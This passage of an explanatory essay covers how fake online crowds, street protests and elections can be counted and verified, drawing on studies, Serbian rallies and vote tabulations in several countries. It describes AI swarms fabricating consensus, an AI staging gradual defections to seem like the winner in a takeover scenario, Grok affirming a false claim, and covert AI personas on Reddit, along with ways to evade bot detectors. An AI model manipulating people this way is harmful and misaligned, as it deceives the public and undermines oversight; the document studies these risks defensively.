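The label is more useful as extra evidence about accounts that investigators already suspect. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, had long thought that Iran's government controlled certain accounts that posed as British people discussing Scottish independence. The new panel showed that one of them connected through an Iranian Android app.

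Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the US. X placed half there and half elsewhere. After the location panel appeared, the accounts placed elsewhere posted 13.1% less than expected from the trend among those placed in the US. The drop was 29.2% for accounts placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe, where more of the mismatches may be Americans who have moved.

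Before the change, the mismatched accounts had posted more scams and cryptocurrency promotion than the others but were not more partisan. Many probably wanted to make money. A state-run operation has less reason to stop when someone exposes its location, and it can hide that location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country. Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* cites an X employee who said the company had once rejected such labels, partly because bad actors might manipulate them. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that the labels also expose users to repression from abroad.

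The mismatched accounts were also newer on average, but a patient attacker can open accounts years in advance or buy old ones, and a real movement attracts people who have just joined the platform. A recent username change is a slightly better clue that an old account has a new owner.

### How platforms look for coordination

A platform can also compare accounts with one another. If two accounts each shared ten links last week and eight were the same, a simple similarity score is 0.8. Detectors usually give rare links more weight, because thousands of people share a front-page story but few find the same obscure blog by chance. They can score wording, hashtags and timing in a similar way, then connect the pairs that score above a threshold and look for clusters.

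Timing is one sign of whether accounts are independent. If two unconnected people each post ten times a day at random moments over the same 16 waking hours, they will post in the same minute about once every ten days (10 × 10 ÷ 960 matches a day). Two accounts that do so five times a day almost certainly have something in common.

Accounts that post at the same times may be reacting to the same television program. If two people each post ten times during a one-hour debate, chance alone gives them one or two matching post times. A protest after shocking news has the same effect on thousands of people, who also share the same video and repeat the same slogan. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance for any given pair will occur about 50 times.

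AI personas that vary their wording and timing may score no higher on measures of coordination than strangers who happen to agree. A platform could lower its threshold to catch the personas, but it would then flag more of the strangers. It can also check information that outsiders never see, such as devices and payment details, though a well-funded attacker can vary these too.

Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistics of real movements. They suggest releasing simulated swarms into a copy of a platform's network to find out what its detectors miss, but they give no error rates. Anyone who relies on a detector needs to know what share of fake accounts it catches and what share of real people it flags during a burst of genuine activity. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of users on an ordinary day might flag 20% during a protest. If 10,000 real people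 took part, their opponents could then claim that 2,000 of them were bots.

Takedown reports are more reliable than a score if the platform explains its evidence, but they usually come after the crowd has had its effect. X suspended @American soon after the panel appeared, and it was unclear which rule the account had broken. Chuai and colleagues found that X had suspended 3.0% of their mismatched accounts and 0.3% of the others, but their data didn't show when. The absence of a report means little, since Musk has cut the teams that looked for covert networks.

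### The swarm paper's proposals

Schroeder and colleagues would require platforms to run detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them. The detectors would look for fake identities and coordination without judging whether posts are true. Platforms would also publish audited figures on bot traffic, promptly disclose which accounts they had flagged, and give people a way to contest mistakes.

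Users would get optional "AI shields", which label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let people hide them. Users' reports would also feed a shared warning system. Schroeder and colleagues concede that a swarm could abuse the warning system by reporting its opponents and approving its own posts.

Their fourth proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nongovernmental organizations and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified incident reports. Regulators could act on the reports, but the observatory would not punish anyone.

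Platforms have a reason to resist these measures, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Users can't easily punish a platform for bots they don't recognize. Politicians may not help either, since some benefit from manipulation. A government with power over detectors could use it selectively against platforms or critics it dislikes. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest commercial pressure, such as barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. Someone would still have to decide which platforms comply, so this reduces the danger of political misuse but doesn't remove it.

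The bot-traffic figures would need more detail to help readers judge whether a particular crowd is real. A platform could truthfully report that 5% of its accounts are fake even if 60% of the accounts behind one campaign are, because attackers concentrate fake accounts where they will have the most effect. The observatory seems more useful here, provided it can investigate a single campaign within days.

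### Estimating a crowd from its marked members

Verified-human marks offer another way to estimate how many members of a crowd are real. Suppose 10,000 accounts endorse a proposal and 800 of them carry a mark. If the platform allows one marked account per person and nobody has rented out a credential, at least 800 endorsers are real people. Many of the other 9,200 may be real too. If *M* endorsers carry the mark, and a share *q* of real people in this group carry it, then

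real endorsers ≈ *M* ÷ *q*.

If 800 of 10,000 endorsers carry the mark, the estimate of how many are real depends on how common the mark is among real users. At a rate of 20%, about 4,000 endorsers are real and 6,000 are fake. But if only 8% of the real users in this group carry it, all 10,000 are real. Chance affects the estimate much less than this rate does. With 4,000 real endorsers and a rate of 20%, the number of marks would rarely differ from 800 by more than 50, which would change the estimate by about 250 people.

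The share of people who carry a mark can vary a lot between groups. Xiao and colleagues compared 2.85 million Twitter accounts before and after the company began selling badges. Accounts that posted conservative content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were more likely to gain one. Uptake of verified-human marks could also differ between groups. If 25% of one party's supporters carry a mark and 5% of another's do, 500 marked endorsers suggest 2,000 real endorsers in the first party and 10,000 in the second.

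A platform that wants outsiders to estimate the number of real endorsers therefore has to publish the share of users who carry the mark by group, such as country, language and the topics people follow. It also has to exclude fake accounts when it calculates that share. If 16 million of 100 million accounts carry the mark, the rate across all accounts is 16%. But if 20 million of the accounts are fake and unmarked, the rate among real people is 20%. With 800 marked endorsers, using 16% instead of 20% would raise the estimate from 4,000 real endorsers to 5,000.

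A pollster could independently measure the share of real supporters who carry the mark by asking a random sample of people whether their account has it and which side they support. If 70 of 350 supporters who use the platform have a mark, the rate is probably between 16% and 24%, and the crowd of 10,000 includes roughly 3,300 to 5,100 real people. The pollster could reuse this rate for later crowds until people's habits change.

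A campaign can deliberately raise the verification rate among its supporters. If it has 4,000 real supporters and persuades enough of them to verify themselves to raise the rate from 20% to 40%, 1,600 will carry verification marks. Anyone still assuming a 20% rate would estimate 8,000 real supporters.

Renting marks is an even cheaper way to distort the estimate, because at a rate of 20% each mark seems to represent five real people. To make all 10,000 accounts look genuine, an attacker needs 2,000 marks and already has 800 from real supporters. The other 1,200 would cost $36,000 at $30 each, the alleged black-market price of a World ID. Marking all 6,000 fakes would cost $180,000. The minimum number of real people is therefore harder to inflate than the estimate, and a checker should report both.

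### Marking accounts or showing verified totals

Badges next to names may do little to change how people react to a crowd. Xiao and colleagues cite two studies from 2019, before Twitter sold its badge. Vaidya and colleagues found that people didn't treat the badge as a sign of credibility or say they were more willing to share posts from accounts that had it. Edgerly and Vraga found that the badge had no significant effect on how credible people thought a news tweet or its source was.

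Chuai and colleagues found that X's origin labels, too, made no significant difference to the average number of replies and reposts that a mismatched account's post received. This may be because readers had to open the profile to see the label. The Chinese platform Weibo makes such information more visible by showing people's locations beside their posts as well as on their profiles. According to research that Chuai and colleagues cite, this reduced participation across provinces and increased abuse based on where people came from.

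These studies tested reactions to accounts and posts, not to the number of supporters. Someone who sees 10,000 likes won't check every profile, however clear the labels are. A platform could instead show "10,000 likes, 800 from verified people". Readers would see the second number as they form an impression of the crowd, and an attacker could raise it only by obtaining more credentials.

A platform could also verify a total without publicly marking anyone's account. A dissident could prove privately to the platform that a like comes from a person it hasn't already counted, and keep an ordinary-looking pseudonymous profile. If the platform published the nullifiers and proofs, as in the bridge petition, outsiders could check the total themselves instead of trusting a company that profits from large numbers. Small or live totals would need the same precautions as the petition's.

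Schroeder and colleagues worry that as AI posts multiply, people and ranking algorithms will fall back on badges, fame and follower counts, and ordinary people will lose their audience. Labeling verified accounts could make this worse if platforms hide everyone without a label. Showing a total of verified people instead keeps unverified people visible, but if 800 of a post's 10,000 likes come from verified people, readers could mistake 800 for the size of the whole crowd. To prevent this, the platform could also show how common verification is in the group the crowd is drawn from. If that figure is about 8%, a minister could see that all 10,000 likes might be real.

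## Counting street crowds and votes independently

A minister who distrusts likes and online polls can look at street crowds and votes instead. Ten thousand people in a square are much harder to fabricate than ten thousand accounts, and a vote usually leaves an official results sheet at every polling station. Neither check needs credentials, but governments and oppositions often publish very different totals.

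### Measuring a standing crowd

People in the middle of a crowd tend to overestimate its size, according to New Statesman's *How can you tell how big a protest march is?* (2019). A counter can do better by measuring the ground the crowd covers:

crowd = occupied area × people per square meter.

Journalists call this the Jacobs method. Today I Found Out's *How Do the Media and Police Estimate Crowd Sizes?* (2014) credits it to Herbert Jacobs, a newspaperman who taught at Berkeley in the 1960s and watched Vietnam War protests from an office window. His rules of thumb come to about one person per square meter in a loose crowd, two or three in a dense one and just over four in a packed one.

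The person counting draws the crowd's edges on a map, subtracts stages and parked vehicles, and splits the rest into zones. They then find each zone's density by counting heads in a few sample squares on overhead photos. *All the protestors fit to count* (Choi-Fitzpatrick, Juskauskas and Sabur, 2018) describes the high cost of renting an aircraft for such photos as one of several obstacles, but a cheap drone can now take them.

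Density causes most of the error in crowd estimates. Kekic (2026), in *Mass protest in Belgrade signals declining support for government*, reports an estimate by the Archive of Public Gatherings, a Serbian group that counts crowds, for an antigovernment rally in central Belgrade on May 23, 2026. The rally covered 107,000 square meters at about 1.7 people per square meter, which gives about 182,000 people. The Archive published a range of 180,000 to 190,000.

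The range is too narrow, because an error of 0.1 people per square meter in the density would change the total by 10,700, more than the width of the range. At 1.5 people per square meter, the total would be about 160,000, and at 2 it would be 214,000. But President Aleksandar Vučić put the crowd at just under 34,000, which would give each person more than three square meters. No plausible error in the density explains a figure that low.

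The method is more reliable for ruling out impossible claims, because only so many people fit in a given space. In January 2025 Serbian tabloids claimed that 100,000 people had attended a rally for the ruling party in Jagodina. SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers, calculated that this would have required 17 people per square meter.

### Counting a march as it passes

A march has no fixed area, since people join and leave along the route. Counters can stand on a footbridge and count the people who cross a line below. They only need to count during a sample of minutes. If an average of 900 people cross per sampled minute and the march takes two hours to pass, about 108,000 people crossed.

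Counting marchers at a single line misses anyone who joins after it or leaves before it. A second line catches most of these people but counts many marchers twice, so the counters need to ask a sample of people at the second line whether they passed the first. Suppose 100,000 people cross line A and 120,000 cross line B, and 70% of those at B have also passed A. Then 84,000 people crossed both, and the total is 100,000 + 120,000 − 84,000, or 136,000.

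Organizers and police in Hong Kong have given very different estimates of the same march. For a march in June 2019, organizers estimated more than a million people and the police 240,000, according to CJR's *How many really marched in Hong Kong?* (2019). For the annual pro-democracy march a few weeks later, organizers claimed 550,000 and the police 190,000. Donnelly (2019), summarizing a New York Times article, reports that a count combining human counters with AI software found 265,000, so the police estimate was too low but much closer than the organizers'.

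### Belgrade, March 15, 2025

In Serbia, the independent counters usually disagreed far more with the police. Students led months of protests against corruption after a station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people. Their largest rally, in Belgrade on March 15, 2025, drew about 107,000 people according to the interior ministry and 275,000 to 325,000 according to the Archive.

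The Archive's usual method is public. In *The Changing Face of Protest*, a 2024 interview in Diplomacy and Commerce, its counter Aleksandar Gubaš explains that the group marks people by hand on photos and video and uses software only to add up the marks, because automatic counting had proved error-prone. The group rounds its numbers and revises them when better footage turns up. Gubaš estimates that anyone could check a result in two or three hours. According to Beta Briefing's *NGO*, the group has found over years of counting that most gatherings average about 1.5 people per square meter, although a student rally in December 2024 exceeded two.

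The March rally was unusually hard to count. YUCOM's *Okupljanje studenata u blokadi „15. za 15”* (2025), a report by Serbian human rights lawyers who sent six observers, describes why. The organizers moved the program that morning from the parliament to Slavija Square, so the crowd had two centers. City buses weren't running, and columns of people were walking in from several directions. The rally also ended early, after clashes near the parliament. Phone data wouldn't have been reliable either, because the signal disappeared around Slavija at about 4 p.m. The Archive's estimate was a range 50,000 people wide. Vreme's *Arhiv javnih skupova* (2025) reports that the Archive considered a more precise estimate impossible, partly because the situation in New Belgrade, across the river, was unclear.

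The ministry's method is unknown. Its announcement, which Periskopi's *Serbian MPB* reproduces, cites only "police estimates" for all locations. *Serbia's Vucic Says Government Gets 'The Message' After Biggest Protest In Decades* (2025) gives the authorities' range as 88,000 to 107,000.

Part of the gap could come from what each side counted. The police figure of 107,000 was for the peak of the protest, according to PBS's *More than 100,000 protestors rally in Belgrade against Serbia's president and government*, and more people attend a long event than are there at any one moment. But for the total to reach 275,000, most of the peak crowd would have had to leave and be replaced within a few hours, in a city without buses. The density is also hard to reconcile with the police figure. If the crowd covered only as much ground as the smaller rally of May 2026, 107,000 people would have had about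 a square meter each, yet PBS reported that people could hardly move.

Other rallies provide better evidence about the ministry:

| Gathering | Official figure | Archive's figure | Official as a share of Archive's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student protest, March 15, 2025 | 107,000 | 275,000–325,000 | 33–39% |
| Student protest, June 28, 2025 | 36,000 | 140,000 | 26% |
| Government supporters, November 5, 2025 | 47,500 | 14,000 | 339% |
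| Their opponents nearby, same day | 2,600 | 10,000 | 26% |
| Student protest, May 23, 2026 | 30,500–34,300 | 180,000–190,000 | 16–19% |

The June figures come from Vreme's *Archive of public gatherings* (2025), and the Archive expected its estimate to change by up to 10%. The ministry's numbers were low for opponents and high for supporters, which a cautious method would not explain because it would produce low numbers for every crowd. Kosanović (2025), in *Serbian Ministry of Interior Claims That Nearly 50,000 People Attended the Gathering*, checked the November claim with mapping software. The government's supporters stood on roughly 6,000 square meters, so a crowd of 47,500 would have meant almost eight people per square meter.

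Transparentnost Srbija, an anticorruption group, asked the ministry for any document showing how it had estimated the size of a rally in April 2025. The ministry replied that it had none. The group's *Žalba zbog uskraćivanja i otežavanja pristupa informacijama* describes another request that autumn. A police official had announced that more than 144,000 people attended progovernment rallies at 125 places, and the group asked for the number at each place. The answer came 39 days later and repeated only the total.

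The same complaint cites media reports that some people at those rallies had received 50 euros each to attend. Estimates based on the space a crowd fills can't distinguish paid attendees from sincere ones.

The Archive seems to have some sympathy for the protests. Gubaš called demonstrations against a lithium mine an "organic national resistance". But in the same interview he called the idea of hundreds of thousands of people on Belgrade's streets a myth, and about half a year later his group counted roughly 300,000. The Archive's March total is probably much closer to the truth than the ministry's, though it could easily be wrong by tens of thousands.

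### Real crowds dismissed as fake

Such counts rely on photos, and AI has made it easier to claim that the photos are fake. On August 7, 2024, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, held a rally at an airport near Detroit. Her campaign said about 15,000 people attended. Four days later, Donald Trump wrote that nobody had been there and that Harris had used AI to create the crowd in a widely shared photo.

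News photographers and television crews had recorded the same crowd from other angles, and some of the video had aired live. Thousands of people had stood in the crowd. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed the photo and found no sign that anyone had generated or altered it. The independent recordings and witnesses were stronger evidence than the forensic analysis, which can miss a good fake. To fake them, a forger would have had to plant matching pictures with several competing news organizations and persuade thousands of local people to lie.

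The crowd was real, but Harris still lost Michigan in November. The Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024), which compares the candidates' rallies, warns that crowd size has no simple relationship with the chance of winning.

On October 18, 2025, millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump, and the broadcaster MSNBC showed an aerial view of a packed Boston Common. Posts on X claimed that the footage was from 2017, and Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, wrongly told users that the claim was true. Fact-checkers confirmed the date by matching the footage with other videos of the Common from that day.

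The 2017 claim was plausible, because a large crowd had gathered on the Common that year and people pass off old footage as new. An image search that finds a similar crowd in the same park doesn't show that the two videos are the same. A checker needs to find the supposed original and compare details that change, such as signs, scaffolding and the leaves on the trees.

Organizers can prepare for such claims by inviting rival news organizations to film from fixed points, keeping the original files, and having people in different parts of the crowd record the same landmark at the same minute. An outsider can then check whether shadows, weather and movements agree across the recordings. Filming this way takes little effort but has to be done during the event.

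### How parallel vote tabulation works

A crowd shows only who came. An election also counts people who stay away from demonstrations, but the authorities add up the votes and could change the total. In a parallel vote tabulation, an independent group estimates the result from a random sample of polling stations:

1. Before the vote, the group gets a full list of stations and draws some at random, usually within each region so that every region has its proper share. It keeps the selection secret, or officials might behave well only where observers are coming.
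2. It posts a trained observer at each selected station from opening until the end of the count.
3. The observer copies the figures from the official results sheet and sends them to a central office.
4. The office checks that the figures add up, phones observers about anything odd and chases missing reports.
5. Analysts add up each candidate's votes in the sample and divide by all the valid votes there. They correct for any region with too many or too few stations.
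6. The group publishes its estimate and margin of error, which anyone can compare with the official result.

In August 2026 the Christian Churches Monitoring Group posted 1,500 observers at a sample of stations in every constituency of Zambia (CCMG (2026) calls the method "process and results verification for transparency"). Suppose a candidate's share typically differs from one station to the next by 15 percentage points, as measured by the standard deviation. With *n* stations and a spread of *s*, the 95% margin of error is about

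1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n* = 1.96 × 15 ÷ √1,500 = 0.76,

or roughly 0.8 points either way. If each station has 400 voters, the sample contains 600,000 ballots. It is only as precise as a random sample of about 17,000 individual voters, because people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike. That is still far more precise than an ordinary opinion poll, and nobody has to reveal a vote to an interviewer.

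An estimate from a sample of polling stations can't settle a very close race. If it puts a candidate at 50.4%, the true figure could be on either side of 50%. Missing reports can cause larger errors than chance. If a fifth of the observers never report, and the candidate did 10 points better at their stations than elsewhere, the estimate will be 2 points too low.

In Nigeria's Ekiti State, the observer group Yiaga Africa received reports from 246 of the 250 polling stations it sampled in a 2026 election for governor, according to Channels TV (2026). It estimated turnout at between 34.0% and 38.1% and said an official figure in this range would be accurate. TVC News' *Ekiti governorship election turnout is between 34.0, 38.1* (2026) reports that the group would not release its assessment of the result until the electoral commission had announced the official one. Officials then can't adjust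 a false result to fit the group's estimate, but the public has no independent estimate of the result until after the announcement.

### Serbia, 2026

A vote count eventually measured the Serbian movement's support. Vučić called an early parliamentary election for October 25, 2026, and the students backed a list of candidates. CRTA, a Serbian observer group, planned to send observers to a random sample of 500 polling stations, according to its *Campaigning without the paperwork*.

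Vučić conceded within two hours of the polls closing. Global Times' *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026) reports that he cited a stratified sample, which takes a set share of polling stations from each part of the country. The pollsters Ipsos and CeSID had also put the students well ahead.

The first official returns suggested the opposite. Pančevac's *RIK* (2026) reports that Vučić's list led by 54.69% to 36.04% at the first 203 stations the electoral commission processed. A random sample of 203 stations would rarely be wrong by more than about 2 points, but these early returns put the students 17 points too low. The stations that report first may be smaller or more rural than the rest, so their results can mislead even if no sheet is falsified.

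| Count | Student list | Vučić's list |
|---|---|---|
| First 203 official stations | 36.0% | 54.7% |
| CRTA, election night | 51.5% | 40.4% |
| CRTA, next day | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Final official result, share of all ballots | 53.0% | 39.0% |

CRTA's election-night figures come from Zëri's *CRTA* (2026), and its figures for the next day come from Federalna's *CRTA* (2026). The final shares follow from the vote totals in Kurir's *RIK saopštio konačne rezultate izbora u Srbiji* (2026). CRTA's last estimate was within about half a percentage point of the final share for both lists, although its sample left out prisons and voters in Kosovo and abroad. CRTA also projected 138 seats for the students, give or take two, and they won 140.

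An election can be tabulated accurately and still be unfair, because votes that somebody bought or cast under another name appear on the sheets like any others. CRTA's observers saw people photographing their ballots at half of the stations, which lets a voter prove their choice to a buyer or a boss. Officials failed to check identities consistently at 8% of the stations, and CRTA received reports that voters had been moved to polling stations abroad without their consent.

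### Chile, 1988

Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, was less willing to accept defeat. On October 5, 1988, Chileans voted on whether he should stay in power for eight more years. Opposition representatives at polling tables across the country sent the results to the opposition's own computer center. A separate civic group estimated the result from a sample.

That evening, with a tiny share of the voting tables counted, the government announced that Pinochet was ahead. It then published few further results for hours. The opposition's figures showed him losing. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a conservative politician who had supported Pinochet, acknowledged the defeat on television. General Fernando Matthei, the head of the air force and a member of the ruling junta, then told reporters outside the presidential palace that the No side had won. Matthei later said that Pinochet had asked the junta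 for emergency powers that night and that its other members had refused. The government conceded in the early hours, and the official count gave No about 56% of the valid votes.

The independent counts made a false result harder to announce, because the generals knew that the opposition could disprove it. They still had to choose between backing Pinochet and accepting the result. It probably helped that, under his own constitution, Pinochet stayed on as president until 1990 and as head of the army until 1998 despite losing.

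### Belarus, 2020

Independent observers had little access to the vote count in Belarus's presidential election on August 9, 2020, when President Alexander Lukashenko sought a sixth term. Officials announced that he had won 80.1% of the vote and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 10.1%, or about 588,600 votes.

Programmers built a platform called Golos ("voice" or "vote"), where people registered with a phone number, reported their vote and could upload a photo of their ballot. More than a million people took part and sent over 500,000 photos. Most said they had voted for Tsikhanouskaya.

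Although the users were volunteers, their reports provided a minimum for Tsikhanouskaya's vote. If roughly a million people voted for her, the official count of 588,600 was false regardless of what everyone else did. For the official count to be right, about four in ten of those reports would have had to be duplicates or lies. Some people own two phone numbers, and a phone check is much weaker than a personhood credential, but cheating on that scale would have been hard because it also required faking ballot photos.

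The platform and its partners also collected photos of official results sheets from 1,310 of the country's 5,767 polling stations and published their findings within two weeks. Tsikhanouskaya had about 471,700 votes on those sheets, an average of 360 per station. For the official total to be correct, she could have averaged only 26 votes at each of the other stations. The sheets were not a random sample, and city stations are larger and their voters were more likely to support her, but this hardly explains a fourteenfold difference.

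The evidence showed that the official result was invented, but it did not establish the real result or prove that she had won a majority. A million votes was about a sixth of all those cast, and Lukashenko was ahead even on the photographed sheets, some of which were probably false. In November 2020 Wolfgang Benedek, whom 17 countries had asked to investigate through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, concluded that the election had not been transparent, free or fair and recommended a new one.

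Hundreds of thousands of people protested. The police detained tens of thousands, and Tsikhanouskaya went into exile within days of the vote. Russia lent the government money and offered police reinforcements. Lukashenko took office again that September in an unannounced ceremony and began a seventh term in 2025. The authorities have since banned voters from photographing their ballots, which protects people from vote buyers but also makes another count like Golos much harder.

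### Venezuela, 2024

Venezuela's opposition had better evidence because it came from the voting machines. When polls close, each machine prints a tally sheet with its totals and a code that is hard to forge, and party witnesses are entitled to copies. Before the election of July 28, 2024, the opposition trained volunteers to collect these copies.

The electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won 51% of the vote, against 44% for Edmundo González, but it never published the results from individual voting machines. By the next evening the opposition had more than 70% of the machines' tally sheets, and it soon put them online for anyone to search. It eventually published sheets from about 83% of the roughly 30,000 machines, with about 7.3 million votes for González (67%) and 3.3 million for Maduro (30%).

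These sheets weren't a random sample either, but they covered so many of the machines that this hardly matters. González led by about four million votes. If the missing machines averaged as many votes as the others, they held about two million, so he would have won even if all of those votes had gone to Maduro.

The remaining question was whether the sheets were genuine. A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample and found the original security features on all of them. The Carter Center, a US organization that had observed the election, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic, and later obtained original sheets that supported the opposition's total. A separate parallel vote tabulation, based on roughly 1,000 sheets from a random sample, estimated about 66% for González and 31% for Maduro. The government called the published sheets forgeries but did not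 publish its own copies, which could have proved the claim.

The supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, confirmed his victory. The authorities arrested about 2,000 people in the protests that followed, and González fled to Spain in September. Maduro began a new term in January 2025. On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured him. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over instead of González.

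### Why the evidence was not enough

The Venezuelan evidence was at least as strong as the Chilean, and most of the public could look at it online. The outcomes differed because of how the people who controlled the police, the army and the courts responded. In Chile, members of the junta refused to help Pinochet ignore the result. In Belarus and Venezuela, the commanders stayed loyal. Many had reason to, since they owed their positions or income to the ruler and could expect prosecution under a new government. An officer thinking of changing sides also needs to believe that other officers will do the same, which no one can learn from a tally sheet.

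A count can make that choice easier if it comes with reassurance for the losers, such as an amnesty, a share of power or a safe way out. There must also be an institution that can act on the count, such as a court that will order the electoral council to publish its records. Foreign governments can add pressure by refusing to recognize the winner, as many did in both cases, but Russia's support greatly weakened that pressure on Lukashenko.

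Vučić's list lost Serbia's election but still won 103 of the 250 seats, and he told supporters that they were used to being in opposition. Few in the student movement had dared to believe that he would concede so quickly, according to *Serbia's Vucic concedes defeat in historic election win for student protest movement* (2026).

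## What people do when they learn the true number

An honest count can fail to sway the people in power, as Venezuela's did, but it may still change what everyone else does. Researchers have tested this in small experiments that showed people true or false numbers and recorded their responses. Most of the experiments concern popularity, such as how many others like a song or support a policy. The results may not apply to an opportunist deciding whether to side with an AI, because that person wants to know who will win.

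### A fake vote and an upside-down chart

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured the effect of a single fake vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site that worked much like Reddit, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some new comments one fake upvote, gave others one fake downvote and left the rest alone.

A fake upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because they attracted more real downvotes but even more real upvotes, leaving the comments with about the same score as untouched ones. Readers did not correct undeserved praise in the same way. A fabricated crowd of supporters is a form of undeserved praise, so the public can't be relied on to correct it unprompted.

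Other signs of approval do less. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, studied 2,442 posts and comments by fairly new Reddit users and gave most of them a $1 award, from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. The awards didn't make recipients write more over the next 12 hours or increase the response to their later posts. Recipients who heard from a bot that they had won a lottery wrote slightly less. But this experiment tested whether praise encourages a writer, whereas a fabricated crowd mainly has to impress onlookers.

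In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effect of false download counts on a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Once an honest ranking had formed, Salganik and Watts reversed it in some copies of the site, so that the least popular song appeared with the count of the most popular one, and so on down the list. From then on, the site added real downloads to the false totals.

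For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered over time, but popularity remained a poorer guide to quality than in the unaltered market, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

The best songs could recover because people judged them for themselves. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment of this kind with about 14,000 users and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a recovery can then speed up. Even if many people follow the ranking, when a large number ignore it and choose what is best, their choices improve its position, which gives others a reason to choose it too.

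Political crowds are less likely to correct themselves in this way. Anyone could judge a song for free in a few minutes, and most songs still didn't recover. Citizens might be able to judge an AI-run ministry after a trial period, but they can't experience an AI's victory before deciding whether to join its side. Salganik and Watts also never told visitors that the numbers were false, so their experiment can't show how visitors would have reacted to a correction.

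### Fake comments and advance warnings

A forger can also fabricate the crowd's opinions. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments disguised as the views of ordinary readers. The comments shifted people's political opinions and made them less certain of those opinions. In a follow-up by Zerback and Töpfl, summarized by the University of Passau, a few such comments were enough to distort readers' idea of public opinion.

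Both studies also tested three kinds of warning that people read before they saw the comments. The only kind that worked set out the specific argument the fake comments would make and rebutted it in advance, as EU vs Disinfo explains, and its effect soon wore off. A government therefore shouldn't expect a general campaign about fake crowds to protect people months later. It would have to guess the forger's argument and keep repeating the rebuttal. A count published after the crowd appears doesn't depend on such a guess, but neither study tested one.

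### AI agents in the majority

Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could fabricate a consensus. Several experiments in 2026 tested how people respond when AI agents disagree with or outnumber them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people from the UK and US into group chats with three agents that were openly AI. Each person discussed one question of fact and one of values. In some chats, all three agents disagreed with the person from start to finish. In others, one agent disagreed at first, and the other two adopted its view one at a time.

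On questions of fact, people who faced unanimous opposition changed their opinions faster and by more than those in the gradual version, with a medium to large difference of about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. On values, people changed their opinions less and the pattern was weaker. This makes the takeover scenario more worrying, because whether an AI will win is a question of fact, and three chatbots might influence someone's forecast even if that person would never let them decide what is right.

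People ended up more confident when agents switched sides gradually than when only one agent disagreed throughout. An AI could therefore make itself look like the winner by staging a series of defections instead of producing its whole crowd at once. But some participants noticed agents repeating themselves or switching sides without a reason, suspected that someone had arranged it, and resisted. Evidence that a crowd has a single author may therefore weaken its influence even before anyone has counted its real members.

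Earlier studies disagreed about whether people treat several AIs as several opinions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites one in which people regarded AI as a search tool and didn't think a claim was more reliable when several agents agreed on it. However, that study asked about social issues with no right answer.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which randomly paired players each described the same abstract shape and saw how closely their descriptions matched. The share of AI agents ranged from none to 75%, and the players didn't know which of their partners were AI.

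With three agents in the group, the players agreed more than an all-human group did, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. With eight agents, agreement fell by 23%. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was high again, but the people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, which was to list triangles and squares where people saw a rabbit sitting down. The people in this group used the final description but were less happy with it than people in the group with three agents were with theirs.

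The game rewarded matching, so players had reason to copy the majority whatever they thought of it, much as an opportunist would. However, six people is a very small sample, and people are unlikely to have strong feelings about what to call a shape.

Players were also less willing to copy a partner they believed was an AI, except in the group with 18 agents, where this reluctance disappeared or even reversed. Labeling AI agents may therefore help most while they are still a minority.

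In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared what people say in public with what they write in private. They gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas with suggested answers that went against common moral views. Some participants heard six actors on a video call give the same answer. Others heard it from one supposed AI, which in some sessions also gave reasons. After answering aloud, each person filled in a private form.

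With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones. With the AI, 2.6% differed when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People went along with the AI that gave reasons about as much as with the six actors, but they almost always gave the same answer in private, so it seems to have persuaded some of them. A secret poll would have shown that much of the support in the video calls was pretense. A poll would be less useful against an AI that had changed people's minds, because their support would be real. The experiment used only one AI voice, so it doesn't show what a majority of AIs would do.

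In the best-known field experiment, researchers secretly ran AI accounts with invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. Moderators revealed this in April 2025, after the experiment had ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the accounts' tactics, which relied on argument and false identities instead of a fabricated majority.

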